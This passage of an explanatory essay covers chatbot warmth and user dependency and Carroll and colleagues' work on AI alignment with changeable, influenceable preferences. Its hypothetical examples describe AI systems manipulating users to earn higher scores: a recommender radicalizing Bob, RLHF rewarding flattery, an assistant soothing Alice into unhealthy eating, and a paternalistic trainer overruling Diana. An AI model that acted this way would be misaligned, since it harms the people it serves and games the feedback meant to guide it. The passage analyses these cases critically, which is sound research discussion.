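The 23% who came to like the chatbot less but want it more fit the pattern of a developing dependency. That share isn't alarming by itself, because about a quarter of people would show this pattern if their scores rose or fell at random. The comparison between chatbots is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had personal conversations with a warm chatbot instead of political conversations with a cold one.

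This attachment did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health over the month. The warm chatbots left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but the improvement shrank with time. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, regardless of how warm the chatbot was.

A warmth setting of 0.5 produced the most engagement and attachment, and people reacted less well to the warmest chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 other models. The median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a setting of 0.28, and models had been getting warmer since 2023.

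They conclude that the short-term preferences typically used to train chatbots overstate people's lasting approval of this behavior. But people still rated the warm chatbots higher after twenty sessions, so a reward model trained on late ratings would also have scored them higher, though by a smaller margin. A bigger problem is that neither early nor late ratings of engagingness measure whether the conversations benefit people. The thumbs-up data used for the withdrawn GPT-4o update had the same limitation.

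### When the system changes the person

A month with a warm chatbot made people want more AI companionship, and a company could cite that demand as a reason to offer more. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by giving each of a person's states of mind its own reward function. Each function scores everything a system might do, including what it might do when the person is in a different state. They suggest that satiation and hunger generally shouldn't count as changes in the reward function, since someone who refuses a second breakfast because they're full hasn't changed their mind about breakfast.

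In their main example, a system decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy content. If it does, Bob is a conspiracy theorist the next day. If it doesn't, he is his usual self. The two Bobs score the system's options as follows:

| | Show the content | Don't show it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts as his usual self and the system shows him the content for five days. He scores the first day at −100, then becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each of the other four at 100, for a total of 300. If the system never shows him the content, he scores each day at 10, for a total of 50. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though his usual self would score the five days with the content at −500.

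Over two days, the manipulation wouldn't be worthwhile, because −100 + 100 = 0 is less than 20. A system that doesn't plan far ahead might therefore avoid it, but such a system is more likely to choose kinds of influence that bring immediate gains and do their damage later. For example, clickbait attracts attention today and makes people distrust the service tomorrow.

With a perfect record of Bob's state of mind, the system could predict every score in the table, but it would still have to decide which version of Bob to take the scores from. Adding up whatever he feels at each moment is also a choice rather than a neutral default, and in this case it favors the version of Bob that the system created.

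The scores alone aren't enough to make the choice either. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge gives her energy, and she then scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and Bob's system to leave him alone. No rule based only on the scores can do both.

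Carroll and colleagues adapt a third case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but once he became one, he would hate it.

### Five standards for choosing

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding which preferences a system should serve. Five of them cover the main alternatives. In the table, Bob starts as his usual self, Diana starts tired, and Derek hasn't yet taken up poetry.

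| Preference served | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one held at each moment | Show the content | Nudge | Leave alone |
| The initial one | Don't show it | Don't nudge | Push toward poetry |
| The later one | Show the content | Nudge | Push, then stop at the end |
| The one endorsed on reflection | Depends which Bob is judged reflective | Depends which Diana | Depends which Derek |
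| Only what every state accepts | Don't show it | Don't nudge | Leave alone |

The argument for serving the preference a person holds at each moment is that they are the one living through that moment. This is usually right for satiation and hunger, since a full diner has no use for the meal they would have ordered when hungry. Bob is the hardest case, because the system gets its high scores by changing him. Carroll and colleagues think that recommenders trained to maximize total engagement over time come closest to serving the preference held at each moment.

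One reason to serve a person's initial preferences is that the system hasn't yet influenced them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. When she later asks for fast food, refusing works much like a phone limit she set the day before. But the same rule would hold people to views they have outgrown. Charlie endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences, and under this rule the chatbot should keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

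One way to soften this rule is to use the preferences the person would have developed without the system. That allows for ordinary growth, but gives a therapist or tutor no credit for helping someone change in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. It also requires guessing what the person's life would have been like without the system.

One reason to serve a person's later preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. Someone who has taken a course knows more about its value than someone who has only read the description. But a system can also get a favorable judgment by changing the person who judges it. If Alice's assistant aims for her final satisfaction, it may do best to soothe her worries about her health and support her unhealthy eating. She ends up sincerely satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request. Carroll and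 colleagues compare standard RLHF to aiming for final satisfaction, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Derek's case shows another weakness of judging by hindsight. By this standard, the assistant should push him to write poetry and let him stop just before the final judgment, because his old ambition would then return and he would approve of a period that he had hated.

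Preferences endorsed on reflection are probably closest to what people mean by their real interests. They can explain why someone might want help resisting the cookies, and Kleinberg and colleagues rely on a version of this standard when they side with the deliberate system. Philosophers have imagined an ideal judge who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Nobody is ever fully informed, so a developer has to guess what the person would want under those conditions or use what they want in some actual state instead.

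Reflection is hardest to apply to Diana. A person can think carefully and decide to spend the evening on the couch, even if her energetic self may seem wiser. A trainer that overrules her because it guesses she would decide otherwise on reflection is being paternalistic. Even if the guess is correct, acting on it might not make her life go well. Serving Derek's ambition to write makes him miserable, even if he endorses that ambition on reflection.

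The most cautious standard, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, accepts a plan only if the person would score it at least as high as doing nothing in every state of mind the system could bring about. Among the plans that pass, it rules out any that could be made better by the person's scores in one state of mind without becoming worse by their scores in any other. The developer therefore doesn't have to decide which version of the person is right. A language tutor that a student values both before and after learning the language would pass.

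Under this standard, a single objection can block almost any plan. Tired Diana, for example, blocks every nudge. The standard also counts preferences that a person would have only after being manipulated. Suppose a course on checking sources is worth 10 to usual Bob and −10 to the conspiracy theorist he could become. The standard rejects the course, even if he never becomes one. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing will often be the only plan that passes. A recommender has to show something, so it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean in its case.

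Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single standard is right in every setting. But they are cautiously optimistic about AI systems, because people manage to help friends and children whose preferences change, even without a general theory of how to do it.

A developer can use different standards for different decisions. A music service could follow the listener's current appetite when choosing the next song, but still enforce a bedtime limit the listener set that morning. If the service may have changed a listener's taste, the listener's current enthusiasm is weak evidence that the change was good. Preferences that people stated before using the service would be better evidence, as would those of similar people whom the service had randomly chosen not to influence.

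The system could also ask people how they are willing to be changed. Someone might welcome nudges toward exercise but not toward a political party, whatever they would think afterward. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions score the system's actions, not changes in a person's state of mind. The timing of the question would also matter, because people who have just spent a month with a warm chatbot are more likely than before to say they want another month.
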